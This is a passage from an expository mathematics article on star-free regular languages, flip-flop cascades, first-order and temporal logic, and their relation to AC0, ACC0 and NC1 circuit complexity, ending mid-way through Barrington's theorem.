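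a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → ¬X b)

expresses membership in (ab)*. Its middle part also rules out words that end in a, because X b is false at the last position. LTL is a standard language for specifying what hardware and software should do over time.

Between 1965 and 1971, several researchers showed that all these descriptions give the same class of regular languages. The table takes its attributions to the original publications from *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (Bojańczyk, 2020) and adds the rows on automata.

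| Description of the language | Who connected it with the others |
|---|---|
| A star-free expression describes it | Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, 1965 |
| Its syntactic monoid is aperiodic | Schützenberger, 1965 |
| Its minimal automaton is counter-free | Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert, 1971 |
| A sentence of FO[<] defines it | McNaughton and Papert, 1971 |
| An LTL formula defines it (apart from the empty word) | Hans Kamp, 1968 |
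| A cascade of flip-flops recognizes it | Krohn and Rhodes, 1965 |

By Kamp's theorem, first-order logic and temporal logic have the same expressive power, including on infinite words. For the last row, *Automata Cascades* (2022) also states the converse of the decomposition, that flip-flop cascades capture only automata without groups.

Because the descriptions are equivalent, a proof can use whichever is most convenient. Newman and Plummer (2026) use this equivalence in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* to study games on graphs. In these games, a property of infinite plays is positional if a player who can enforce it can do so without remembering earlier moves. They prove that LTL can express every positional property that a finite automaton on infinite words can recognize.

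### From flip-flops to formulas

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem gives a proof that every counter-free automaton has a first-order formula. Take a cascade of h flip-flops for the automaton, each with states 0 and 1. Let Sᵢ(x) express that flip-flop i is in state 1 just before the automaton reads position x. The instruction that flip-flop i receives at x depends only on the letter at x and the states of the earlier flip-flops. One can therefore use AND, OR and NOT to combine conditions on the letter at x with the formulas S₁(x), …, Sᵢ₋₁(x) into a formula Setᵢ(x), which expresses that flip-flop i receives "set to 1" at x, and a corresponding formula Resetᵢ(x) for "set to 0".

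A flip-flop that starts in state 0 is in state 1 if some earlier position set it to 1 and no position since has reset it:

Sᵢ(x) = ∃y (y < x ∧ Setᵢ(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z ∧ z < x → ¬Resetᵢ(z))).

If the flip-flop starts in state 1, it may never have been reset, which adds the alternative ∀z (z < x → ¬Resetᵢ(z)). For the first flip-flop, Set₁ and Reset₁ mention only letters, so S₁ nests two quantifiers. Each further level adds two more. The same formulas without the conditions y < x and z < x describe the states at the end of the word. The whole cascade therefore becomes a sentence with at most 2h nested quantifiers, however long the input is. The names x, y and z are enough at every level, because each formula can reuse any name whose outer value it does not use.

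For (ab)*, two flip-flops are enough, both starting in state 0. The first is in state 1 when the last letter was a. The second is an error flag. It changes to 1 if the automaton reads a while the first flip-flop is in state 1, or b while it is in state 0, and nothing ever resets it. On the input abba, the second b raises the flag. The cascade accepts if both flip-flops end in state 0. The translation gives

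P(x) = ∃y (y < x ∧ a(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z ∧ z < x → ¬b(z)))

for the first flip-flop, and the acceptance condition becomes

¬∃x ((a(x) ∧ P(x)) ∨ (b(x) ∧ ¬P(x))) ∧ ¬∃y (a(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z → ¬b(z))).

This sentence nests three quantifiers rather than four, because the error flag never resets.

*On Cascades of Reset Automata* (Borelli, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the language of a single flip-flop by the regular expression Σ*RI*, where Σ is the alphabet, R contains the letters that set the accepting state, and I contains the letters that keep the current state. If the start state accepts, the language also includes the words in I*. The language of words that begin with the letter a does not fit this pattern, so it needs a second flip-flop. The first flip-flop records whether reading has begun, and the second records whether the first letter was a.

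Temporal logic with past operators expresses the behaviour of a flip-flop even more directly. The formula for one level is "not Reset since Set", evaluated at the previous position. To get a formula with future operators, one can write a past formula for the reversed language, which is also star-free, and then replace "since" with "until" and "previous" with "next". Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) used a weak version of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem in this way to give a short proof that temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

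*The Krohn-Rhodes Logics* (2023) shows that flip-flops are the only prime automata that the past operators of LTL can capture. It then adds operators for the other prime automata, which lets the logic express languages that are not star-free. Bojańczyk describes a similar extension that has an operator for each finite group and defines all regular languages.

First-order sentences can also be translated into star-free expressions. Call two words k-equivalent if they satisfy the same sentences with at most k nested quantifiers. Bojańczyk shows that this relation divides the words into finitely many classes. The outermost quantifier of a sentence ranges over positions, and once a position with some letter a is fixed, the rest of the sentence reduces to separate conditions on the parts before and after it. Each class for k + 1 is therefore a Boolean combination of languages LaK, where L and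 K are classes for k. For k = 0 the only class is A*, so by induction every class is star-free, and so is the language of any first-order sentence, which is a finite union of classes. Conversely, a first-order formula can express a concatenation by quantifying over the position where the first part ends and applying one formula to each side.

### Why no first-order formula defines (aa)*

We still have to show that first-order formulas define only counter-free languages. The usual proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, on two words. In each round, Spoiler picks a position in one of the words, and Duplicator answers with a position in the other. Duplicator must match the letters and the order of all the positions picked so far. Duplicator can survive k rounds exactly when the two words are k-equivalent.

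If both words consist only of a's and each has at least 2ᵏ − 1 letters, Duplicator can survive k rounds even if the lengths differ. Spoiler's first choice splits one word into a left part and a right part. If either part has fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 letters, Duplicator answers so that the corresponding part of the other word has the same length. Otherwise, Duplicator splits the other word so that both parts have at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 letters. In both cases, the two left parts are either equal or both long enough for Duplicator to survive k − 1 more rounds, and so are the two right parts.

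For k = 3, the words may have seven and eight letters. If Spoiler picks the fifth letter of the longer word, four letters remain on its left and three on its right. Duplicator picks the fourth letter of the shorter word, which leaves three on each side. Two rounds remain, and three letters on each side are enough for two rounds.

A sentence with k nested quantifiers therefore cannot distinguish a word of 2ᵏ − 1 a's from one of 2ᵏ a's. For every k ≥ 1, the first length is odd and the second is even, so no first-order sentence defines (aa)*. No first-order sentence defines parity either, by the same argument with ones instead of a's.

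The same argument works when each letter is replaced by a copy of any word w, so w repeated 2ᵏ − 1 times is k-equivalent to w repeated 2ᵏ times. Concatenation respects k-equivalence, so the equivalence classes form a finite monoid, and the equivalence of these two powers makes it aperiodic. This monoid recognizes every language defined by a sentence with k nested quantifiers, so the syntactic monoid of each such language divides it and is also aperiodic.

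Straubing and Weil reach the same conclusion without games, by tracking how each quantifier affects the number of repetitions. Suppose a formula without its outermost quantifier cannot distinguish q copies of w from q + 1 copies, whatever comes before and after them. The outermost quantifier marks one position. In a block of 2q + 1 copies, this leaves at least q unbroken copies on one side, so the full formula cannot distinguish 2q + 1 copies from 2q + 2.

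*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) shows that a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula with future operators nested n deep has the same truth value on every word made up of more than n a's. LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, so a star-free language over a single letter is either finite or contains all words beyond some length.

We can prove directly that cascades of flip-flops are counter-free. Suppose a cascade of h flip-flops reads the same word u repeatedly. On the first flip-flop, u either has no effect or always leaves the same state, so its state at the end of u stops changing after the first reading. From the second reading on, the second flip-flop therefore receives the same instructions each time, and its state at the end of u stops changing after the second reading. The same argument applies to each later flip-flop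 in turn, so after h readings the state of the whole cascade at the end of u no longer changes. The map x that u induces on the cascade's states therefore satisfies xʰ = xʰ⁺¹, and the cascade has no counter.

### The cost of testing for counters

Since the syntactic monoid is finite and computable, an algorithm can decide whether a regular language is star-free. Straubing and Weil describe a simple one that minimizes the automaton, lists the elements of its transition monoid M, and checks that x^(|M| − 1) = x^|M| for every element x. For a minimal automaton with ten states, the list can have ten billion entries.

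A different method needs far less memory. It guesses a state q and then a word u, one letter at a time, storing only the map that the letters so far induce, as a list of n states. It then applies the map to q repeatedly and checks whether q first returns after more than one step. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can replace the guessing and at most square the memory needed. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

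Sang Cho and Dung Huynh proved in 1991 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. The problem is hard even for minimal automata, so minimizing the automaton first does not help. *Deciding FO-rewritability of regular languages and ontology-mediated queries in Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) generalizes their proof. The generalized proof takes a Turing machine with limited memory and an input, and uses small automata that each check one part of a written record of a computation. One automaton combines these checks, and its language is star-free exactly when the machine rejects the input, so a fast test for counters would also quickly determine whether any such machine rejects its input.

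The upper bound also holds when the input is a two-way nondeterministic automaton, which can move back and forth over the word and choose among several transitions. *Deciding FO-definability of Regular Languages* (2021) gives a polynomial-memory algorithm for this case. For languages of labelled trees instead of words, whether any algorithm can test first-order definability is a long-standing open problem, according to *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025).

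### How compactly cascades describe star-free languages

The flip-flop cascade of a counter-free automaton can be exponentially larger than the automaton. *Tight Bounds on the Complexity of Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* (Maler and Pnueli, 1990) proves this lower bound and an exponential upper bound. Translating the cascade into logic can increase the size further. For automata on infinite words, Boker and colleagues turn a counter-free automaton into a future-only LTL formula with doubly exponential nesting depth and triply exponential length. They know of no earlier bound for this translation with a fixed number of exponentials.

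A cascade for a star-free language may need many levels. For example, the minimal automaton for the language of all words with at least h letters has h + 1 states, and a cascade for it needs at least h flip-flops. By the argument about repeated readings, a cascade with fewer would reach the same combined state after h − 1 letters as after h. The flip-flops cannot form a binary counter, which would need only about log₂ h bits, because a counter's lowest bit has to change at every step and a flip-flop's instructions never depend on its own state.

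This lower bound also holds for memory cells with more than two values, by the same argument. Such cells can still shorten a cascade for other languages. Borelli, Geatti and colleagues show that, over a fixed alphabet, any cascade of h such cells has an equivalent cascade of two-state cells whose length is at most proportional to h². This follows from encoding each cell in binary, because the cell at level i never needs more values than an exponential function of i.

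Describing each level of the cascade also takes space. The last of n flip-flops reads the input letter and the states of all n − 1 earlier flip-flops, so its transition table covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of states for every letter. Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues (2026), in *The Σ-Chain Product*, avoid these tables by using a Σ-chain, a restricted cascade in which each component reads only the input letter and the state of the component just before it. The total size of a Σ-chain of flip-flops grows linearly with the number of components.

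A Σ-chain of h flip-flops can recognize the language of words with at least h letters. The first flip-flop changes to 1 at the first letter, and each later one changes to 1 at the next letter after its predecessor does. The total size of the chain's tables is proportional to h, whereas the tables of any ordinary cascade of flip-flops for this language have a total size of at least about 2ʰ. This gap depends on writing out every table in full. A Σ-chain is itself a cascade whose components ignore most of the states they could read, and short formulas for the transitions would remove the exponential gap in this example.

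If the components may also permute their states, Σ-chains recognize all regular languages. The construction copies the states of earlier components into later ones, so that each component can read all the information it needs from its immediate predecessor. The number of components stays the same, but the number of states per component can grow exponentially along the chain. The construction does not work for flip-flops alone, because a component that should keep its own value may still have to update its copy of an earlier state, which can turn "keep" into a permutation. Σ-chains of flip-flops recognize only star-free languages, but whether they recognize all of them is open. Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues showed that finite unions of such chains cover all languages with an R-trivial syntactic monoid, those whose minimal automaton never returns to a state it has left.

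Some counter-free automata have short cascades for a different reason. In a Wheeler automaton, a type that comes from data compression, the states are ordered and every transition maps an interval of states to an interval. *Cascade products and Wheeler automata* proves that a linear number of reset components is enough for any such automaton. It also shows that a cascade of two Wheeler automata has at most as many reachable states as the two have in total, whereas for counter-free automata in general the number can be as large as the product.

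## Which finite automata AC0 circuits can simulate

Every counter-free automaton has an equivalent first-order formula, which translates almost symbol by symbol into a circuit of constant depth. AC0 circuits can therefore simulate all counter-free automata, and they can also simulate some automata with counters. A 1992 theorem gives the exact condition for AC0 simulation in terms of the maps that words of equal length induce.

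### From formulas to circuits

Consider the formula

∃x ∀y (a(x) ∧ (x < y → ¬b(y))),

which expresses that some a has no b after it. If a stands for "set to 1", b for "set to 0" and a third letter c for "keep", these are the inputs that take a flip-flop from state 0 to state 1. In a word of length 3, x can take three values, so ∃x becomes an OR of three cases. Each case is an AND over the three values of y. Once x and y have values, x < y is simply true or false, and only the tests on letters remain. What is left is the circuit

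(a₁ ∧ ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₃) ∨ (a₂ ∧ ¬b₃) ∨ a₃,

where a₁ is true if the first letter is an a, and so on.

Barrington and Maciel (2000) prove the general case in the same way in *Lecture 4*. They move all k quantifiers to the front of the formula, fix the input length n, and build a tree of gates. Each ∃ becomes a level of OR gates and each ∀ a level of AND gates, and every gate has n inputs, one for each position the variable can take. The tree has nᵏ leaves. At each leaf, all the variables have values, so a comparison such as x < y is a constant, a test such as a(x) reads one input letter, and a fixed number of gates can evaluate the rest of the formula. The circuit has depth k plus a constant and size O(nᵏ).

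The tree can be much larger than necessary because it computes the same facts at many leaves. A smaller circuit has one gate for each subformula and each choice of positions for its free variables, so its depth depends on how deeply the quantifiers are nested. In a cascade, for example, the formula Sᵢ(x) is true when some position y before x set flip-flop i to 1 and no position between them reset it. Computing it takes one OR gate for each x and a few AND gates for each pair (x, y), so each flip-flop adds a constant number of layers and about n² gates. A fixed cascade of h flip-flops therefore becomes a circuit of depth proportional to h and size O(n²), which proves that every counter-free automaton is in AC0.

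Tesson and Thérien report a 1985 result of Chandra, Fortune and Lipton that every regular language in AC0 has constant-depth circuits with barely more than n wires, far fewer than n². The number of wires is O(n · g⁻¹(n)), where g can be any primitive recursive function, including ones that grow so fast that g⁻¹(n) is below 10 for any practical input length n. A faster-growing g requires more layers.

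The translation also works for first-order formulas with arbitrary numerical predicates. A numerical predicate is a test whose result depends only on positions and the length of the word, such as x < y, x + y = z or "x is a prime number". The designer of a circuit for length n can evaluate every such test in advance and build in the result as a constant, so these formulas stay within AC0. Barrington and Maciel also prove the converse. A circuit of polynomial size has few enough gates to number them with k-tuples of positions, for some constant k. Numerical predicates can then describe the type of each gate and the wires between gates, and a formula can define the gates' values one level at a time.

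With these predicates, formulas can define non-regular languages, such as the set of words with m a's followed by m b's. For even input length n, a single AND gate can check that the first half contains only a's and the second half only b's. No finite automaton recognizes this language, because it would need a different state for each m. Parity is regular but not in AC0, so neither AC0 nor the class of regular languages contains the other.

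### Counters that follow the position

No formula of FO[<] defines (aa)*, yet the language is in AC0, because the circuit for each length can have the answer built in. Straubing and Weil (2015) express this in logic by adding the numerical predicate x ≡ 0 (mod 2), which holds at even positions when the numbering starts from 1. The sentence

∀x (∀y (y ≤ x) → x ≡ 0 (mod 2))

then defines (aa)*, since it requires the last position to be even.

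The same thing happens in languages where the letters do matter, such as the set of words over {a, b} that have an a at some even position. The minimal automaton has to track whether the next position is odd or even until it finds such an a, so the letter b swaps two of its states and is a counter. A circuit doesn't have to track this, because each position has its own input wires. It needs only one OR gate, which reads the letters at the even positions.

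The star-free languages are therefore a strict subset of the regular languages in AC0. (aa)* is the simplest regular language that is in AC0 but not star-free.

### The exact condition

Let η be the function that sends each word to its element in the syntactic monoid of a language L, that is, to the map it induces on the states of the minimal automaton. Let Aᵗ be the set of all words of length t, so that η(Aᵗ) is the set of monoid elements that words of length t can produce. Barrington, Straubing and colleagues (1992), in *Regular languages in NC*, proved that the following conditions on a regular language L are equivalent:

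- L is in AC0.
- For every t, the set η(Aᵗ) contains no nontrivial group.
- A formula of FO[<] with additional tests of the form x ≡ 0 (mod q), for constants q, defines L.

A language that meets the second condition is called quasi-aperiodic. The condition allows groups in the syntactic monoid, as long as words of a single length never produce all the elements of such a group.

The theorem requires no uniformity condition, so the designer may build any information about the positions into the circuits. For regular languages, only the remainders of positions modulo a constant are useful. *Visibly Counter Languages and Constant Depth Circuits*, by Krebs, Lange and Ludwig, extends the result to automata with an unbounded tally that each input letter raises, lowers or leaves unchanged. Such an automaton can compare the number of a's with the number of b's. Every language of this type in AC0 can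 be defined by a first-order formula whose only extra predicate is addition of positions.

The second condition covers infinitely many lengths t, but checking one suitable length is enough. Some length s satisfies η(Aˢ) = η(A²ˢ), because the monoid has only finitely many subsets. For the smallest such s, the set η(Aˢ) is closed under multiplication and is called the stable semigroup. In Göller and Manuel's restatement of the theorem, L is in AC0 exactly when its stable semigroup is aperiodic. To see why no other length needs checking, suppose that η(Aᵗ) contains a group G. Then η(Aᵗˢ) contains all products of s elements of G, which together make up G. But η(Aᵗˢ) equals η(Aˢ), so the stable semigroup contains G.

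| Language | Largest group in the syntactic monoid | s | Stable semigroup | In AC0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)* | trivial | 2 | ab, ba and 0 | yes |
| (aa)* | C2 | 2 | the identity | yes |
| Words over {a, b} with an a at an even position | C2 | 2 | four elements, all with xx = x | yes |
| Parity | C2 | 1 | C2 | no |
| Words over {1, 2} whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 | C3 | 2 | C3 | no |

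The alphabet of (aa)* has only one letter, so there is only one word of each length, and no length produces both elements of C2. For parity, the words 0 and 1 already produce both. Checking single letters is not enough for the last language, because the letters 1 and 2 produce two elements of C3 but not its identity. The two-letter words 11, 12 and 22 produce all three elements.

Straubing and Weil express the condition as an equation that compares two words of equal length. Let ω be a positive number for which x^ω is idempotent for every x in the monoid. The language is quasi-aperiodic exactly when

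(x^(ω−1) y)^ω = (x^(ω−1) y)^(ω+1)

whenever x and y are the images of two words of the same length. In a group, x^ω is the identity and x^(ω−1) is the inverse of x, so x^(ω−1)y is the difference between the effects of the two words. For parity, the difference between 0 and 1 is the swap, and the equation fails. For (aa)*, two words of the same length are always identical and there is no difference to accumulate.

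To turn a quasi-aperiodic language into a formula, we cut the input into blocks of length s and treat each block as a single letter of a larger alphabet. Nonempty sequences of blocks map only to elements of the stable semigroup, and the empty sequence maps to the identity. These elements form an aperiodic monoid, so the results on counter-free automata give a first-order formula about blocks. To turn it into a formula about the original word, we let each position divisible by s stand for the block that ends there. The block's other letters are at the s − 1 preceding positions, which the formula can also refer to. A case distinction handles any letters left over at the end of the word, of which there are fewer than s.

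### Neutral letters

If a language has a neutral letter, such as "keep" for the flip-flop, any word can be padded with it to any greater length without changing the word's effect. For large enough t, the words of length t therefore produce the entire syntactic monoid, so requiring that no single length produce a group is the same as requiring that the monoid contain no group. A regular language with a neutral letter is therefore in AC0 exactly when its minimal automaton is counter-free.

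For regular languages with a neutral letter, "star-free" and "in AC0" are interchangeable. These languages include the word problem of every finite monoid, where the identity element is the neutral letter, and any state-tracking task with an input that means "do nothing".

Adding a neutral letter b to (aa)* gives the words over {a, b} with an even number of a's, which is parity with different letters. A word's length no longer determines whether its number of a's is even, and the language is no longer in AC0. Straubing and Weil describe the same step as a substitution that replaces a by itself and b by the empty word. Substitutions that replace every letter by words of one fixed length cannot take a language out of AC0, because a circuit can compute in advance where each letter ends up.

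A regular language with a neutral letter is star-free exactly when it is in AC0. The two properties can also agree without a neutral letter. For example, the language of 1s and 2s in the table has none, and it is neither star-free nor in AC0. The properties disagree exactly when the syntactic monoid contains a nontrivial group and the stable semigroup does not.

Clemens Lautemann and Denis Thérien conjectured that every language in AC0 with a neutral letter, regular or not, is star-free. Tesson and Thérien recount that this claim, known as the Crane Beach conjecture, is false. The 1992 theorem implies that no regular language can be a counterexample. The conjecture also holds for formulas whose only numerical predicates are order and addition.

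### Why a group at one length rules out AC0

The lower bound in the 1992 theorem is proved by a reduction from counting modulo a prime. Suppose that η(Aᵗ) contains a nontrivial group G with identity e. Then G has an element g of some prime order p, and some words u₀ and u₁ of length t produce e and g, respectively. Replacing each 0 in an n-bit input with u₀ and each 1 with u₁ gives a word of length tn that produces gᵐ, where m is the number of ones and g⁰ means e.

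If L had AC0 circuits, they could determine whether p divides m. For each j from 1 to p − 1, the elements gʲ and e are different, so by the definition of the syntactic monoid there are words vⱼ and wⱼ for which exactly one of vⱼu₁ʲwⱼ and vⱼu₀wⱼ is in L. We run p − 1 copies of the circuit for L, giving the j-th copy the constructed word between vⱼ and wⱼ. If p divides m, every copy gives the answer for e. Otherwise, the product is gʲ for some j from 1 to p − 1, and the j-th copy gives the opposite answer. An AND gate then combines the results.

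For the language of 1s and 2s, one can replace each 0 bit with 12 and each 1 bit with 22. The digits of 12 add up to 3 and those of 22 to 4, so modulo 3 each 0 bit adds nothing and each 1 bit adds 1. For example, 101 becomes 221222, whose digits add up to 11. Dividing 11 by 3 leaves remainder 2, the number of 1s in 101.

The two words must have the same length so that each input letter of the circuit for L depends on just one bit and the substitution adds no depth. With words of different lengths, the position of each letter would depend on all the earlier bits. For (aa)*, the obvious choices are aa for 0 and a for 1, but finding the length of the resulting word would then require counting the 1s first.

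Substituting group elements for bits also gives lower bounds on other resources, such as communication. *Bridges between Algebraic Automata Theory and Complexity Theory*, by Tesson and Thérien, applies the method to two parties who hold alternate elements of a sequence from a monoid and want to find its product. If the monoid contains a noncommutative group, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the sequence.

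It remains to show that AC0 circuits cannot count modulo a prime. The proof is short for parity and circuits of depth two. Suppose an OR of AND gates computes parity. If an AND gate outputs 1 on some input without reading every bit, flipping an unread bit changes the parity but leaves the gate's output, and therefore the circuit's, at 1. This is a contradiction, so every AND gate that can output 1 must read all n bits, and it outputs 1 on exactly one input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have the required parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates.

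Adding a layer can greatly reduce the number of gates needed to compute parity. For 100 bits, a depth-two circuit needs more than 10²⁹ gates, but a depth-three circuit can do it with 10,753. The depth-three circuit splits the bits into ten blocks of ten. An OR of 512 ANDs computes the overall parity from the block parities and their negations. An AND of 512 ORs computes each block parity, and another AND of 512 ORs computes its negation. The two adjacent layers of AND gates merge into one, which leaves three layers.

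In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that no constant depth brings the number of gates for parity down to a polynomial. Johan Håstad found an almost exact bound in 1986. A circuit of depth d for parity needs at least

2^(c · n^(1/(d − 1)))

gates, for some constant c > 0 that depends only on d. Block constructions like the one for 100 bits match this bound up to the constant in the exponent.

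Håstad's proof sets most of the input bits to random values. He showed that one can then almost always rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs. Switching the two lowest layers in this way puts gates of the same type in adjacent layers, where they merge, so the depth falls by one. Whatever values the fixed bits receive, a circuit for parity must still compute the parity of the remaining bits or its negation. After d − 2 rounds, a depth-d circuit with too few gates would become a depth-two circuit of small gates that still computes the parity of many bits, which is impossible. The proof also works for sums modulo any prime p, because changing one bit always changes the sum.

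The bound also implies that a parity circuit with polynomially many gates needs depth at least proportional to log n / log log n. Composing about log n maps at a time with lookup tables achieves this depth, so for parity that general method is optimal up to a constant factor.

### How many gates a regular language needs

Göller and Manuel proved in November 2026 that the number of gates is either constant, almost logarithmic (at most about log n · log log n) or linear in n. This trichotomy concerns circuit size, whereas the boundary of AC0 concerns depth. The lower bounds hold for infinitely many n rather than all n, because a language may be trivial at, say, every odd length.

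The language a(b + c)*a, where + stands for "or", needs only a constant number of gates. A single AND gate checks that the first and last letters are a and that each of the others is b or c. Göller and Manuel showed in an earlier paper that the regular languages that need only a constant number of gates are exactly those that formulas with one variable and arbitrary numerical predicates can define.

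That paper also proves that no regular language lies between constant and logarithmic size, because a circuit with very few gates has to treat many positions in the same way. The language of words with at least two 1s is a simple example. Each gate can read the bit at a given position directly, in negated form, in both forms or not at all, so a circuit with g gates can treat a position in at most 4^g ways. If the input length n is larger than 2 · 4^g, at least three positions receive the same treatment. Consider two words that have 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0 in these positions and 0 everywhere else. In both words the three positions contain at least one 0 and at least one 1, so an AND gate that reads them outputs 0 both times, and an OR gate outputs 1 both times. The circuit cannot distinguish the two words, although only one of them has two 1s. A circuit for this language therefore needs at least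 log₄(n/2) gates.

Two languages over {a, b, c} that look nearly the same show where the other boundary runs:

- (a + b)*c(a + b)c(a + b)* contains the words with exactly two c's and one letter between them. It has almost logarithmic size.
- (a + b)*cac(a + b)* also requires the letter between the two c's to be an a. It needs a number of gates proportional to n.

A circuit can recognize the first language by finding the positions of the c's and comparing them. If there were only one c, about log₂ n OR gates could compute its position in binary, with the j-th gate checking whether a c occurs at any position whose j-th binary digit is 1. With two c's, these gates would output the bitwise OR of the two positions, so separating them takes a more elaborate construction. Göller and Manuel give one circuit with O(log² n) gates and constant depth, and another with O(log n · log log n) gates and depth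 O((log log n)²). The smaller circuit uses error-correcting codes to recognize pieces of the positions. The AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra found the proof for the smaller circuit, and Göller and Manuel checked the proof and rewrote much of it.

For the second language, the circuit must also look up a letter at a position that it has to find first, while a's and b's fill the rest of the word. Consider the pairs of words

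uᵢ = a³ⁱ cac b³⁽ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁾ and vᵢ = a³ⁱ cbc b³⁽ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁾

for i = 1, …, n − 1. Each uᵢ is in the language and each vᵢ is not. Assume that the circuit has only AND and OR gates, and that its inputs are tests of whether the letter at one position belongs to a given set. A gate separates a pair if it outputs 1 on uᵢ and 0 on vᵢ. The output gate separates all n − 1 pairs.

Göller and Manuel's key step is that a gate can separate at most one pair that none of the gates feeding into it separates. Suppose an AND gate separates two such pairs, i and j, with i < j. For each pair, the gate must then read a test that accepts a and rejects b at the middle position between the c's. But uᵢ has a b at the middle position of pair j, so the test there fails, and the gate outputs 0 on uᵢ and does not separate pair i. For an OR gate, vⱼ has an a at the middle position of pair i, so the gate outputs 1 on vⱼ and does not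 separate pair j. The circuit therefore has at least n − 1 gates for words of length 3(n + 1).

Every regular language that can be recognized with fewer than linearly many gates is in AC0, since the circuits with O(log² n) gates have constant depth. Some languages that need linearly many gates are also in AC0, such as the star-free language (a + b)*cac(a + b)*, but others, such as parity, are not. Deciding which of the three size classes a language belongs to is PSPACE-complete if the language is given as a nondeterministic automaton.

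## Solvable and non-solvable groups: ACC0, TC0 and NC1

Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot count modulo 2 or any other prime. ACC0 adds gates that do this. These gates can compute products in cyclic groups directly, and several layers of them can compute products in any solvable group, meaning one that breaks down into cyclic groups. The smallest non-solvable group is A5. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the word problem of any non-solvable group is at least as hard as any problem in NC1.

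### Two layers of counting

Tracking the cups in a three-cup shell game is a computation in S3, the group of all six permutations of three objects. Let r move every cup one place to the right, with the last cup moving to first place, and let s swap the first two cups. S3 is also the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle, where r is a rotation and s a reflection. Every element of S3 is either a rotation (1, r or r²) or a rotation followed by s.

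Counting the r's and the s's separately is not enough to find a product, because rs and sr are different permutations. But they obey the rule

sr = r⁻¹s,

so an s can move to the right past an r if the r turns into r⁻¹. Moving every s to the end of the sequence inverts each r once for every s that came before it. The product therefore takes two steps:

1. For each position, find the parity of the number of earlier reflections.
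2. Count each r as +1 if that parity is even and as −1 if it is odd, and add up these values modulo 3.

The total gives the rotation, and the parity of all the reflections shows whether a final s follows it. For the sequence r s r r s r r s, the steps give:

| Input | r | s | r | r | s | r | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of earlier reflections | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
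| Contribution to the rotation | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | – | +1 | +1 | – |

The contributions add up to 1 and there are three reflections, so the product is rs. In a cascade, C2 comes first and C3 second, and the state of C2 determines whether C3 moves forwards or backwards.

A circuit can compute all the parities in parallel, with one modular gate for each position. A few AND gates then compute the signs, and a second layer of modular gates adds them up. ACC0 allows only one modulus per circuit family, but 6 works for both layers. A number k is even exactly when 3k is divisible by 6, so a modulo-6 gate that receives every wire three times tests parity. If it receives every wire twice, it tests whether k is divisible by 3.

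Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved in 1987 that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size with gates modulo a prime p cannot count modulo any other prime. The word problem of S3 includes counting modulo 2 and modulo 3, so these circuits cannot solve it for any p.

### Solvable monoids

The commutator of two group elements g and h is ghg⁻¹h⁻¹, which equals the identity exactly when g and h commute. The commutators of a group G generate a subgroup, and the quotient of G by this subgroup is commutative. G is solvable if repeating this step, each time taking the subgroup generated by the commutators of the previous one, eventually leaves only the identity.

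For S3, the commutators generate the three rotations, which commute with one another, so the process ends after two steps. For S4, the 24 permutations shrink to 12, then to 4, then to 1. A circuit can therefore solve the word problem of S4 with three layers of counting, first modulo 2, then modulo 3, then modulo 2 again. For S5, the first step leaves the 60 permutations of A5. The commutators of A5 generate all of A5, so the group never shrinks further.

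A monoid is solvable if all the groups inside it are solvable. Equivalently, according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), its Krohn–Rhodes decomposition needs only flip-flops and cyclic groups of prime order. David Barrington and Denis Thérien showed in 1988 that the word problem of every solvable monoid is in ACC0.

The decomposition gives a short proof. Cascades of flip-flops already have constant-depth circuits, so the proof only has to deal with the counters. For a counter modulo p, a modular gate for each position adds up the instructions the counter has received so far. Like a flip-flop, a counter therefore adds a constant number of layers and about n² wires.

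First-order logic can describe the same computation if it has quantifiers that count modulo a fixed number, such as "the number of positions y with this property is even". For S3, a formula can say that an even number of reflections come before position x, and a modulo-3 quantifier over x can then count the rotations at such positions. First-order logic with these quantifiers defines exactly the regular languages whose syntactic monoids are solvable.

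ACC0 circuits can simulate every automaton with four or fewer states, because all such automata are solvable. Every group inside the transition monoid of an automaton with k states is a group of permutations of at most k objects, and S4 and all its subgroups are solvable.

### Barrington's theorem

With five objects, two permutations of the same type can have a commutator that is also of that type. Let α = (12345), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let β = (13542), which sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The table follows each object through α, β, α⁻¹ and β⁻¹, in that order.

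| Start | After α | After β | After α⁻¹ | After β⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

So αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ = (13254), another cycle through all five objects.

This product computes the AND of two bits x and y if we replace α and α⁻¹ with the identity when x is 0, and β and β⁻¹ with the identity when y is 0. If x is 0, any remaining β and β⁻¹ cancel, so the product is the identity. If y is 0, any remaining α and α⁻¹ cancel in the same way. The product is (13254) only when both bits are 1.

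Barrington extended this to whole formulas. A program is a list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and outputs one permutation if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. The program computes a function f with target σ if the product of all its outputs is σ when f is 1 and the identity when f is 0. For every five-cycle σ, one can build programs as follows:

- **A single bit.** One instruction outputs σ or the identity.
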